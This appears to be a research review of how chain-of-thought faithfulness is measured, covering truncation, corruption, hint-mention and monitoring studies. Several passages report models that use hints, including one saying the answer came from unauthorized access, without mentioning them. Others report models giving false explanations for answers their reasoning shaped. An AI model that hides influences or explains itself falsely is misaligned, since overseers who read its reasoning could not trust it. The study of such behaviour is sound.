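Another way to look for unused text is to find steps written after the model seems to have settled on its answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, using nine open models and seven sets of reasoning problems. At the end of each step, they converted the model's internal signals into probabilities for the next token. If the correct answer's probability was above 0.3, they counted the model as committed to it.

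They flagged a step when the model's apparent commitment disagreed with the text and the correct answer's probability stayed almost the same during the step. A disagreement could occur, for example, when the model seemed committed to an answer it had not yet written. They call these steps "confabulated", though they say the label describes only the timing and doesn't rule out that the steps have some effect. Such steps made up 58% of the mismatches they detected.

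Li and colleagues ran their two causal tests only on chains in which none of their detectors for other kinds of mismatch fired strongly. They selected the flagged step in each chain at which the correct answer was most probable.

In the truncation test, they cut 2,088 chains at the flagged step and had the model answer. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher than when they cut the same chains one or two steps away, and 7.8 points higher than when they cut at random. They interpret this as evidence that flagged steps are empty continuation. But they had chosen the steps at which the model gave the correct answer the highest probability, so high accuracy there is unsurprising. The test confirms that the model was ready to answer at those steps, but provides little evidence about whether it used their content.

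The swap test addresses that more directly. It keeps the whole chain but replaces the flagged step with text of the same length from a flagged step in another problem. Over 1,733 chains, this lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The same swap lowered accuracy by 2.0 points at a neighbouring step and by 2.1 points at a random unflagged step. The difference between flagged and neighbouring steps was statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.039).

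Li and colleagues conclude that the model actively ignores flagged steps. Redundancy would produce the same result, because every other sentence was still there. Even at unflagged steps, the swap lowered performance by only about two points, so most of those steps were replaceable too. Text about a different problem is also easy to disregard, which makes it more like filler than like a planted total of 54, which the model might have used.

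The average also hides opposite effects. Replacing the flagged step lowered accuracy by 0.088 on the PrOntoQA deduction problems but raised it by 0.097 on a task of tracking shuffled objects. So the flagged steps did matter on PrOntoQA, although the detector had marked them as coming after the decision. The team attributes this exception to unusual words and to how closely the steps depend on one another. That fits the redundancy explanation, because a deduction that appears only once has no copy to replace it.

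### Testing copies as a group

To find out whether a null result comes from redundancy, a researcher can remove every copy of the content and then restore the copies one at a time. This works best on problems that the model can't solve without a chain:

1. **List the copies.** Include restatements, checks, the final answer line and any expression that gives the same value. An automatic search finds only exact matches. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), for instance, deletes or masks every occurrence of the correct answer in a chain. A similar search for "56" in the button problem would leave "4 × 14", from which the model could work out the total again.
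2. **Delete them all and force an answer.** Under free continuation, the model may write the content again, which is what Macar and colleagues' resilience score counts.
3. **Delete unrelated text of the same length.** If this changes the answer as often, the size of the gap may be responsible, not the missing content.
4. **Restore each copy by itself.** If no single copy brings the answer back, try pairs.
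5. **Change all the copies to the same false value.** In the button problem, every total becomes 54, and the researcher checks whether the answer becomes 27.

With three copies, steps 2 and 4 take four conditions besides the intact chain, provided that one copy is enough to restore the answer.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The answer survives the deletion of every copy | The model doesn't need the written content, though it may have read it in the original run |
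| Any one copy restores the answer | The copies are interchangeable, and single edits could not have shown an effect |
| Only one particular copy restores it | The model can use that copy but not the others, perhaps because of their wording or position |
| Only several copies together restore it | The listed steps supply different parts of what the model needs |
| The answer survives deletion but becomes 27 when every total is 54 | The model can recompute the total but uses a written one when the text agrees on it |

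Starting with everything removed has an advantage over removing steps one after another. The cumulative removal that Nikankin and colleagues used would discard either the sum or the check, whichever it tried first, and then have to keep the other. One line would look unnecessary and the other important, although the model can use either. That is fine for finding a short chain that still works, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which steps the model used.

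The group test can't show which copy of the total the model read in the original run. The model might have combined the sum and the check, or read only the check and been able to fall back on the sum. Giving the two lines different totals may reveal a preference. For example, if the sum is 54 and the check is changed to 52, an answer of 27 suggests the model used the sum, while 26 suggests it used the check. But a model may handle contradictory text differently from consistent text, as GPT-OSS-20B did in the addition experiments, so even a clear preference is only weak evidence about the original run.

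## Checking the tests against cases where the truth is known

When deletion and corruption disagree about a step, researchers can only tell which result is right if they have tested both methods on examples where they already know whether the model relied on the step. A doctor might similarly check a new blood test on patients whose diagnosis is certain. Such examples are hard to find because nobody can inspect a language model and see directly whether it used a sentence. Researchers have tried to build some, and have also used weaker checks, such as whether a score rises where theory suggests it should.

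### Explanations that are faithful by construction

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) builds examples by controlling a model's knowledge. One question asks whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. Among the supporting facts are that Caesar had three children and Genghis Khan had sixteen. The answer is still yes if sixteen is changed to seven or eleven. If a model now has the number as seven, an explanation that mentions seven children is faithful to the model, and one that mentions eleven is not.

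Each measure then scores both explanations. Its diagnosticity is the share of pairs that it ranks correctly:

D = share of pairs in which score(faithful explanation) > score(unfaithful explanation)

Random scores would give 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava call the whole method causal diagnosticity, and they apply it to four tasks:

- **Fact-checking:** yes-or-no questions about a single fact.
- **Analogy:** questions about countries and their capitals, where the edit changes a capital.
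- **Object counting:** counting the members of a category such as fruit or politicians, where the edit changes what category something belongs to.
- **Multi-hop reasoning:** questions that combine several facts, like the one about Genghis Khan.

The table gives scores from an early version of the study. Truncation removed a third of the explanation, a small model added a mistake by replacing one word with its opposite, and filler replacement turned every character into three dots.

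| Task | Model | Truncation | Added mistakes | Paraphrase | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.752 | 0.493 | 0.561 | 0.824 |
| Fact-checking | Gemma-2-9B | 0.416 | 0.405 | 0.563 | 0.280 |
| Analogy | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.501 | 0.580 | 0.561 | 0.554 |
| Analogy | Gemma-2-9B | 0.300 | 0.599 | 0.509 | 0.551 |
| Object counting | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.468 | 0.579 | 0.609 | 0.432 |
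| Object counting | Gemma-2-9B | 0.286 | 0.417 | 0.581 | 0.266 |
| Multi-hop | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.490 | 0.440 | 0.510 | 0.515 |
| Multi-hop | Gemma-2-9B | 0.465 | 0.550 | 0.535 | 0.470 |

Fourteen of the 32 scores are below 0.5. Only paraphrase scored above 0.5 in all eight cases, and in five of them it beat chance by a statistically significant margin. Neither deletion nor corruption proved the better kind of test. Filler replacement has both the best and the worst score in the table, on different models.

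The published version ranks the measures differently, with filler replacement best overall. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, cite it as showing that truncation is also among the most reliable measures. The kind of filler may explain some of the change. In a later paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava replace the whole chain with a single "..." because they had found that non-repeating filler gives more reliable measurements. A single "..." no longer preserves the chain's length, so this test is closer to deleting the chain.

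### Why graded scores did better

A test can give a yes-or-no verdict based on whether the answer changed, or a graded score based on how far the answer's probability moved. With Qwen2.5-7B, the graded versions of the four tests had diagnosticity between 0.432 and 0.824, while the yes-or-no versions had diagnosticity between 0.004 and 0.278.

The yes-or-no tests probably scored that far below 0.5 because of ties, not because they ranked the unfaithful explanation higher. In most pairs, neither edit would have changed the answer, so both explanations would have received the same verdict, and a tie does not count as a correct ranking. Graded scores hardly ever tie, so part of their advantage is that they give some ranking for nearly every pair, though the table shows that the ranking was often wrong. The published version also warns that graded scores can be sensitive to noise and to the choice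 of model.

The formulas behind the graded scores create another problem. For truncation, filler and added mistakes, the score is the absolute change in the answer's probability, |z − z′|, so a larger change counts as more faithful. For paraphrase it is 1 − |z − z′|, so a smaller change counts as more faithful. On object counting, the scores for paraphrase and filler moved apart as the Qwen model grew:

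| Model size (billions of parameters) | Paraphrase | Filler |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.741 | 0.330 |
| 32 | 0.847 | 0.195 |
| 72 | 0.936 | 0.084 |

A score of 0.084 means that filler replacement separated the two explanations almost perfectly but in the wrong direction. Both columns would make sense if any edit to the unfaithful explanation moved the answer more than the same edit to the faithful one. This is plausible because the unfaithful explanation contradicts a fact given to the model. Including that explanation may lower the model's confidence, and removing it may raise it again. The absolute value counts that rise the same as a fall. Paraphrase's high score may therefore come from the sign in its formula rather than any ability to detect faithful reasoning.

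### What the labels assume

The method works only if the edit changes which fact the model relies on. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava stated the new fact in the prompt and told the model to use it. To check that this worked, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two explanations, expecting the faithful one to be more probable. It nearly always was on fact-checking, but in less than half of the pairs on analogy, which makes the labels on that task doubtful. The models had probably learned the real capitals too well for the prompt to override them.

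They also tried changing the model's weights. With this method, filler replacement's score for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.824 to 0.459 on fact-checking and rose from 0.554 to 0.715 on analogy. Across all the measures, the scores under the two editing methods correlated at 0.90 or more, but two of the other measures scored close to zero under both methods, and those points alone would produce a high correlation.

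The labels record whether an explanation agrees with what the model has been told, not whether the model relies on the explanation to answer. Since the new fact stays in the prompt during every edit, the model can answer from that fact and ignore both explanations. If it does, a perfect test of reliance would give both a score of zero and fail the benchmark. A low diagnosticity therefore shows that a test is bad at picking the explanation that matches the model's knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about whether the test detects reliance.

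Most of the explanations were also synthetic, whereas a model writes its own chain of thought. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote its own explanations, all 16 scores for the four tests fell between 0.47 and 0.58. On analogy and object counting, those explanations often did not mention the edited fact, so incorrect labels may explain the scores here too.

### A necessity score that ranked two models backwards

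Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, used a different yardstick, which is whether the reasoning admits to an influence that the researchers know about. They describe faithful reasoning as a flow of information from the prompt P to the chain of thought C and from there to the answer A, with no shortcut from P to A. This gives three requirements:

- **Sufficiency:** the chain is enough to predict the answer. They measure this by how uncertain a separate model remains about the answer after reading the chain.
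- **Completeness:** once someone has read the chain, the prompt tells them nothing more about the answer.
- **Necessity:** the answer depends causally on the chain.

Their first measure of necessity is a form of deletion. The model answers normally, then answers again while they block its attention from the answer to the chain. The score, KL-Nec, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answer probabilities:

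KL-Nec = D_KL[ p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) ]

A score of 0 means that losing access to the chain made no difference.

One check of KL-Nec added hints to questions from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and kept the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Four other language models judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. They found an acknowledgment in 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's chains and 54.3% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's, so Qwen3-8B should have scored as more faithful. Its KL-Nec score was lower, by a statistically significant margin.

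Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is biased and can't be used by itself to judge which of two models is more faithful. They found a related problem with a similar measure of completeness, which blocks the prompt instead of the chain. In a model trained to repair code, that measure depended strongly on how certain the model was of its answer, but in no consistent direction. They therefore rely mainly on gradients, which measure how much a tiny change to each token's internal representation would affect the answer. Their gradient measure of necessity is the chain's share of the total sensitivity across all tokens. It ranked the two models as expected, as did the measure of sufficiency.

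But the reversed ranking may not be an error. The hint is in the prompt, so a model can write that it is following the hint and still give the same answer when its reasoning is removed. The reasoning would be honest about the hint but unnecessary for the answer. Jia and colleagues say that the three properties are logically independent, so a measure of whether the reasoning is necessary need not agree with a count of how often the model admits using the hint.

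The gradient measure's success is also weak evidence, because with only two models to rank, an uninformative measure would get the order right half the time. And the formula adds up sensitivity over tokens, so a longer chain can get a larger share just because it has more tokens.

### Four tests in eight languages

Another way to check a test is to find a situation in which reliance ought to change and see whether the score changes too. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, propose that models rely more on their reasoning when they can't recall the answer. They expect this for factual questions in languages with little training text. Mathematics problems have to be worked out in any language, so the language should matter much less for them.

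They tested four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on the same 1,347 multiple-choice questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba. Half of the eight subjects depend mainly on knowledge, such as medicine and world religions, and half on reasoning, such as algebra and formal logic. They ran two removal tests and two corruption tests:

- **Truncation** kept only the first third of the chain.
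- **Filler replacement** turned every character into a dot.
- **Added mistakes** replaced one word with its opposite.
- **Paraphrase** reworded the first three-quarters of the chain, and the model wrote the rest.

The score was how much the edit lowered the log-probability of the model's original answer. The slopes below show how this score changes when the amount of text available in a language increases tenfold. A negative slope means that the edit lowers the log-probability more in languages with less text.

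| Test | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | −0.08 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| Filler replacement | −0.15 | 0.08 | −0.23 |
| Added mistakes | −0.16 | 0.01 | −0.17 |
| Paraphrase | −0.22 | −0.03 | −0.19 |

On knowledge questions, the slopes are significantly negative, as predicted, for all four tests except truncation. For added mistakes, the slope implies a fall in log-probability about 1.3 larger in Yoruba than in English, and the measured gap was 1.2. The difference between the two kinds of question is negative for all four tests and significant for three.

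The tests disagree on reasoning questions. Truncation shows a clear trend in the opposite direction, doing more damage in languages with more text, while added mistakes show almost no trend. Someone who ran only truncation would conclude that models rely on their mathematical reasoning most in languages such as English. Resck and colleagues checked whether chain length explained this, since the same content takes more tokens in rarer languages, but controlling for length did not change the slopes. Perhaps the later part of an English chain does useful calculation, while a model that is already reasoning poorly in Yoruba loses less when the text stops early.

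The slope for truncation on knowledge questions changes from −0.08 to +0.015 if the score is the fall in probability instead of log-probability.

Whether the corruption tests agree also depends on how one interprets an answer that changes after paraphrasing. Lanham and colleagues counted such a change against faithfulness. Resck and colleagues count it as evidence of reliance because their paraphrases altered the text heavily and changed the answer in 16% of cases, compared with 8% for added mistakes. Under Lanham and colleagues' interpretation, the same results would make reasoning on knowledge questions in rarer languages more faithful by one test and less faithful by the other.

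### What a one-word mistake moved

On knowledge questions, a one-word mistake lowered the log-probability of the original answer by more than 0.01 in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba. Even a fall in probability from 0.900 to 0.891 meets that threshold. Far fewer answers changed. On questions about world religions, which showed the steepest trend, the share of changed answers rose from 2% in English to about 10% in Yoruba.

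When an answer changed, it changed by about the same amount across languages. Resck and colleagues therefore say that models rely on their reasoning for more answers in rarer languages, but don't rely on it more heavily for each of those answers.

Models were also more confident in their English answers, giving 93% of them a probability above 0.99, compared with 63% of their Yoruba answers. A small influence hardly changes a probability that is already close to 1, so this could create a gap between the languages even if reliance were the same. Within a single language, however, mistakes affected the answers that a model was less sure of no more than the rest (the average correlation was −0.01). This counts against that explanation, although the correlation across languages was −0.97.

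The loss of valid outputs is a more serious problem. The models produced both a chain and a readable answer for 97% of English questions but only 35% of Yoruba ones. Of the four models, Aya did so for 4% of the Yoruba questions and Llama for 13%. Accuracy on the valid outputs was 67% in English and 31% in Yoruba, compared with 25% for guessing. The Yoruba results therefore come from an unusual minority of questions, mostly answered by the other two models.

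When Resck and colleagues repeated the added-mistakes analysis without Aya and Llama, the slope on knowledge questions shrank from −0.16 to −0.06 but remained significant. The difference between knowledge and reasoning questions shrank from −0.17 to −0.06 and was no longer significant. This difference also lost significance when they kept only the edits that changed a single word as instructed, which were 67% of the edits in English and about half in Bengali and Swahili. The prediction about knowledge questions has therefore held up fairly well, but the contrast with reasoning questions is less secure.

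### Does training on one test improve the others?

If several tests measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with three models and two sets of questions in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They sampled several chains for each question, scored them with one test, and trained the model toward the best-scoring chain. In one version, they also trained it away from the worst.

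The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions of OpenBookQA. For the first three tests, a higher score means the edit lowered the original answer's probability more. For paraphrase, the ideal score is 0.

| Trained to improve | Truncation | Added mistakes | Filler | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Truncation | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
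| Added mistakes | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrase | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Training the model on added mistakes nearly doubled its score on the added-mistakes test but did not change its truncation score. Training on filler raised the truncation score more than training on truncation did. The two removal tests, truncation and filler, therefore seem more closely related to each other than to the corruption test, at least for this model.

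Across all models and training methods, a gain on one of these four tests carried over to another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If the tests had nothing in common, scores would improve by chance in about 36 cases. Training on added mistakes lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to react to changes in its text may also react to harmless rewording.

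Sun and colleagues also used the unlearning test of Tutek and colleagues. Training toward chains that did well on this test improved the other measures in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. It was the most dependable training target they tried, but that doesn't show it is the most accurate test. Sun and colleagues state that they measured how far the tests agree, not whether any of them is valid.

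### Learning to follow text or failing to recover

In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found better agreement between corruption and truncation. They replaced one step with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject and let the model continue. If the original answer became clearly less probable, they trained the model on that continuation. They compared the trained model with one trained only to give correct answers. The table shows the results on GSM8K, with both test scores given as falls in log-probability.

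| Model | Replaced step | Truncation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.16 → 1.71 | 3.95 → 5.32 | 50 → 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 → 1.33 | 3.47 → 4.66 | 90 → 87 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 → 1.12 | 2.54 → 3.87 | 90 → 90 |

The training favored continuations in which the model did not recover from the false step, so a higher corruption score might only mean that the model had become worse at repairing errors. But the truncation score rose for all three models on all three sets of problems, even though the training never used truncation. Truncation leaves no error to repair, so this rise suggests that something else changed as well.

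Two features of the experiment make it less convincing. First, the comparison model was trained on final answers without reasoning, which may have taught it to rely less on its chain, so some of the apparent gain may come from that drop in reliance. Second, Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50% to 41%, which is more than the margins of error they give.

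When Swaroop and colleagues left correct answers out of the training entirely, Qwen3-8B's corruption score on GSM8K rose further, from 1.33 to 3.14, but its accuracy dropped from 87% to 39%. A higher score is therefore not always an improvement. They warn that a model trained this way could appear more faithful than it is.

Wang and colleagues got the opposite result on whether gains carry over. They trained models to give the answer a chain supported, even when that answer was wrong, and to ignore misleading cues in the question. Separately, they blocked the answer tokens from attending to the question, so the model had to use the chain to answer. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions.

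| Version | Filler | Truncation | Chain for another answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.962 | 92.2 |
| Training only | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.994 | 94.6 |
| Blocking only | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.968 | 93.4 |
| Both | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.976 | 94.4 |

The two kinds of test disagree sharply in the first row. Replacing the whole chain with filler changed 4% of the original model's answers, but replacing it with a chain that argued for another answer changed 96%. The model could answer these easy questions without reasoning, yet it still switched to the answer the new chain supported, perhaps by copying the chain's conclusion.

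Training barely affected the two removal scores. But the corruption score started at 0.962 and had almost no room to rise, so this result is weaker evidence against a link between the tests than it seems. Swaroop and colleagues measured falls in log-probability, which have no upper limit, and their models' scores rose on both kinds of test.

Blocking raised the removal scores sharply, as one would expect. When the model can't draw directly on the question as it answers, replacing the chain with dots leaves it with little besides the answer options. The high score shows that the altered model needs its chain, but it doesn't show that the original model used it.

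The blocked model could help to check the tests because it is one of the few cases in which researchers know how the question reaches the answer. A test that finds no reliance on the reasoning there is missing something. The check would have to allow for the dots, which can still attend to the question and pass some of it on. That may be why 39% of the blocked model's answers stayed the same when the whole chain was removed, compared with the roughly 25% that guessing among four options would preserve.

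## What the results allow one to say about faithfulness

A deletion test and a corruption test support a claim about one step, in one model, on one set of problems, but papers often call the whole chain faithful or decorative. For each pair of results, the table gives the strongest claim they support and a common claim they don't. The supported claims hold only if rewording the step doesn't change the answer and the model can't copy a final answer line.

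| Deletion effect | Corruption effect | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Large | The model can reach its answer without this step, but a false version of the step changes the answer. | The original answer came from this step. |
| Large | Small | The model needs something that the deletion removed, and it can reach its answer despite this error. | The model ignores what the step says. |
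| Small | Small | With the question and the rest of the chain in place, the model reaches its answer without this step and despite this error. | The reasoning is decorative. |
| Large | Large, with the implied wrong answers | On these problems, the answer depends on what this step says. | The reasoning is faithful. |

The first three supported sentences describe what the model can do after an edit. Only the last describes the original run, and supporting it requires both follow-through and two large effects. A claim should also specify the edit and how the model could respond, as in "Deleting the total changed 3% of answers when the model could keep writing".

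### Dependence, truth and completeness

Suppose a user adds to the button problem, "My teacher says the answer is 27." The model writes "42 + 14 = 54; half of 54 is 27". When a researcher changes the 54 to 56, the model answers 28. Someone who calls this reasoning faithful could mean any of three things:

- The answer depends on the step. This is true, since a different total leads to a different answer.
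- The step says truly why the model gave the answer. This is only partly true. The model did halve 54, but it presents 54 as the result of an addition when it may have picked that number to reach the teacher's answer.
- The reasoning mentions everything that mattered. This is false, because the teacher doesn't appear in it.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) keeps these apart by listing causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness as separate requirements for a faithful explanation.

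Deletion and corruption test the first claim. Follow-through gives some evidence for the second. If the model answers with half of whatever total it reads, "half of the total" is a fair description of what it does with the number. Neither edit provides evidence about the third claim. To test that claim, researchers have to know of an influence and look for it in the text.

Asking a model whether it relied on its reasoning is a poor substitute for corrupting or ablating that reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted short pieces of reasoning into the chains of three reasoning models, which reliably changed the answers. When asked to explain the changes, the models left out the most extreme insertions more than 90% of the time and gave unrelated explanations. So the models gave false explanations for answers that relied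 on the chain.

### When the reasoning leaves out a hint

Much of the evidence that reasoning is unfaithful comes from hint-mention tests. Researchers add a hint to a question, keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and check whether the model mentions the hint in its reasoning. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

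*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that this test wrongly counts an incomplete account as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava gave three small models multiple-choice questions with hints toward a randomly chosen answer the model had not given before. The prompt either said that a Stanford professor favored the answer, included the answer in metadata, or marked it with black squares. When a model switched to the hinted answer, another model acting as judge found no acknowledgment of the hint in about 80% or more of cases.

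The team then ran two intervention tests on those unacknowledged cases. One replaced the whole chain with a single "..." and left the hint in the prompt. The other was Tutek and colleagues' unlearning test. In both tests, a chain counted as faithful if the answer changed. The table shows the results for the professor hint on two of the three question sets.

| Questions | Model | Hint not acknowledged | Filler changed the answer | Unlearning changed the answer |
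|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | Gemma 3 4B | 1,181 of 1,427 | 531 of 1,181 (45%) | 239 of 711 (34%) |
| ARC Easy | Llama 3.2 3B | 158 of 161 | 61 of 158 (39%) | 54 of 83 (65%) |
| ARC Easy | Llama 3 8B | 318 of 345 | 44 of 78 (56%) | 25 of 28 (89%) |
| StrategyQA | Gemma 3 4B | 83 of 102 | 0 of 83 (0%) | 0 of 83 (0%) |
| StrategyQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 68 of 72 | 12 of 68 (18%) | 47 of 56 (84%) |
| StrategyQA | Llama 3 8B | 150 of 152 | 2 of 16 (13%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |

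The totals shrink because some chains were empty and because unlearning applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without a chain. The filler column is easier to interpret. Where the answer changed with filler, the hint in the prompt was not enough by itself, so the chain had contributed something even though it never mentioned the hint.

The unlearning figures depend heavily on the learning rate. In a trial on separate ARC Easy questions, doubling the rate raised the share of Gemma's chains that counted as faithful from 27% to 80%. It also lowered the share of answers to unrelated questions that stayed the same from 96.5% to 88.6%.

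Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of the hint's influence passes through the text. They compared the probability of the hinted answer under different pairings of prompt and chain:

direct effect = P(hint in prompt, original chain) − P(no hint, original chain)

indirect effect = P(no hint, chain written with the hint) − P(no hint, original chain)

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three models on all three question sets. It was larger than the direct effect on two of the sets for Llama 3 8B, but smaller on two for Gemma.

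One of their examples asks whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model wrote that the coin would probably sink or get stuck, and answered no. When given a hint that a professor favored yes, it wrote that the flowing mercury would carry the coin along, and answered yes without mentioning the professor. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* describes the same pattern, in which a hint often nudges the reasoning as the model writes it, so the chain isn't purely a justification made up afterward.

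But the printed chain also ends by stating its answer, so the indirect effect needs the same answer-line controls as a corruption test.

Another of the paper's arguments is weaker. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains acknowledges the hint. With the professor hint, that chance reached about 0.9 for Gemma at k = 16 but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. In their abstract, Zaman and Srivastava attribute much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, but this experiment increased the number of chains rather than their length. A model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its chains would also reach 0.89 at k = 16. Someone overseeing a model usually reads only one chain, and the chance that at least one of sixteen mentions the hint is a poor guide to whether that chain does.

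The judge was also unreliable. It found only 31% of the acknowledgments in 100 cases that the researchers labelled by hand. They therefore repeated both intervention tests on chains with no words referring to the hint, and the overall pattern was the same.

The paper concludes only that the absence of hint words does not prove that reasoning is unfaithful. There is still a strong case for caring about omissions. One hint used by Chen, Benton and colleagues was a statement that the model had obtained the answer through unauthorized access. According to Anthropic, both models usually left this out of their reasoning, and brevity was not the reason, since chains that omitted hints were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned them. A person checking such a chain for misconduct would miss it, even if the answer depended on every line the model wrote.

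### What readers think matters

Even when a model's written reasoning includes the sentences that influenced a later step, readers may not recognize them. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people DeepSeek R1's and Qwen3-32B's reasoning on GSM8K problems. For each of 50 sentences, participants picked which of four earlier sentences, if deleted, would change it. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On the 25 questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right only 40% of the time.

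In one question, the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." It depended on the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not on the one that gave the distance. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model began to write about what it should find first. This is an effect on the next sentence, not on the answer, and the models solved every problem in the study. People who looked for the facts behind the answer may have understood the calculation well and still failed the test.

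Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured effects on the final answer instead. They had the model continue 50 times from each point in its reasoning and recorded how often it reached the answer it had originally given. A step's importance, which they call its advantage, is the change in that probability:

advantage = P(original answer | text up to and including the step) − P(original answer | text before the step)

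A step counted as consequential if, given the data, there was at least a 95% probability that the change exceeded 0.1 in either direction. In one geometry problem, the model began two sentences by questioning whether it had made a mistake. The first sentence did not change the probability, but the second, which identified a sign error, raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

Consequential steps are rare, making up 1.8% of the steps in the main test set. Du and colleagues asked language models to find them from the text alone. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of what measurement noise would have allowed. Models trained for the task did much better on responses that ended in a wrong answer than on those that ended in a right one. Of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in the wrong-answer responses, against a ceiling of about 61%. In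 the right-answer responses, only 8% to 16% were, against a ceiling of 72%. The wrong-answer responses may have been easier partly because the model produced some wrong answers abruptly at the end, where a judge can easily spot them.

A model can rely on a step that has little advantage. If a model would nearly always write "42 + 14 = 56" next, writing it barely changes the chance of reaching 28, so the step's advantage is close to zero. The model may still use the written 56 when it halves the total. Du and colleagues make the same point about a logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. A reader who calls such a step important may therefore be right that the model relies on it, even though its advantage is low.

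### Why one percentage misleads

A faithfulness rate also depends on how one judges whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which 12 open models had switched to a hinted answer. A list of search patterns found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases. Adding a vote of three language models on the cases the patterns missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the hint was a reason for the answer, found an acknowledgment in 69.7%.

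The overall figures hide much larger differences between kinds of hint.

| Kind of hint | Patterns plus three models (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone suggests an answer | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| Answer in metadata | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| Answer obtained unethically | 88.4 | 79.4 |
| Answer in grading code | 80.6 | 77.7 |

A model might write that the professor suggested B, work through the chemistry and say that it also arrives at B. The patterns count this as an acknowledgment because the response mentions the professor. Sonnet does not, because the model presents its own analysis as the reason. The choice of classifier also changes the ranking of the 12 models, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the combined method and seventh under Sonnet. Young had no human labels and doesn't say which classifier is right.

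Sonnet was judging dependence from the text, which the work of Du and colleagues suggests is hard. One could test dependence directly, for example by deleting the sentence about the professor and checking whether the answer changes. The hint would also have to be removed from the prompt, or the model could still use it.

A chain of thought could pass a hint-mention test by openly mentioning a cue, even if none of its steps changed the model's likely answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories about personal conflicts, with and without a cue suggesting that the story's author was not in the wrong. The share of responses containing at least one consequential step was 58% without the cue and 15% with it. When the cue was present, the model agreed with it 95% of the time.

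A statement such as "this model is 70% faithful" therefore leaves out the claim under test, the edit or hint, the classifier and the cases that counted. Young recommends publishing the classifier's full instructions and a range of results from several classifiers. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that researchers should also justify a measure by what the explanation is for. Its main example is the notice a bank sends to explain why it refused someone credit. Disclosure rules make omitting a reason from such a notice a serious failure, but someone who only wants to shorten a reasoning chain can ignore omissions and measure necessity.

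### Reading reasoning to oversee a model

Large effects in both tests, with follow-through, are the most reassuring result for someone who monitors a model by reading its chain. The model needs the content and acts on it, so a change in the text should come with a change in behavior. But the chain may still omit some influences on the model.

A large deletion effect with a small corruption effect is somewhat reassuring if the continuations show the model correcting the error. The model needs something in the text, but it may not act on the errors a reader sees. A small deletion effect with a large corruption effect is less reassuring than it looks. The text can influence the model, but the model can do without that step and might do the same work without writing it out. Two small effects are not reassuring, because the model may be using another copy of the content or may not need the text.

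The difficulty of the problems can change which of these results a researcher gets. Jia and Mu's follow-through rates rose steeply from easy problems to hard ones, and Du and colleagues found fewer responses with a consequential step on GSM8K than on competition problems. A finding that a model ignores its reasoning about Mark's buttons is therefore weak evidence about whether it would ignore a long plan for a difficult task.

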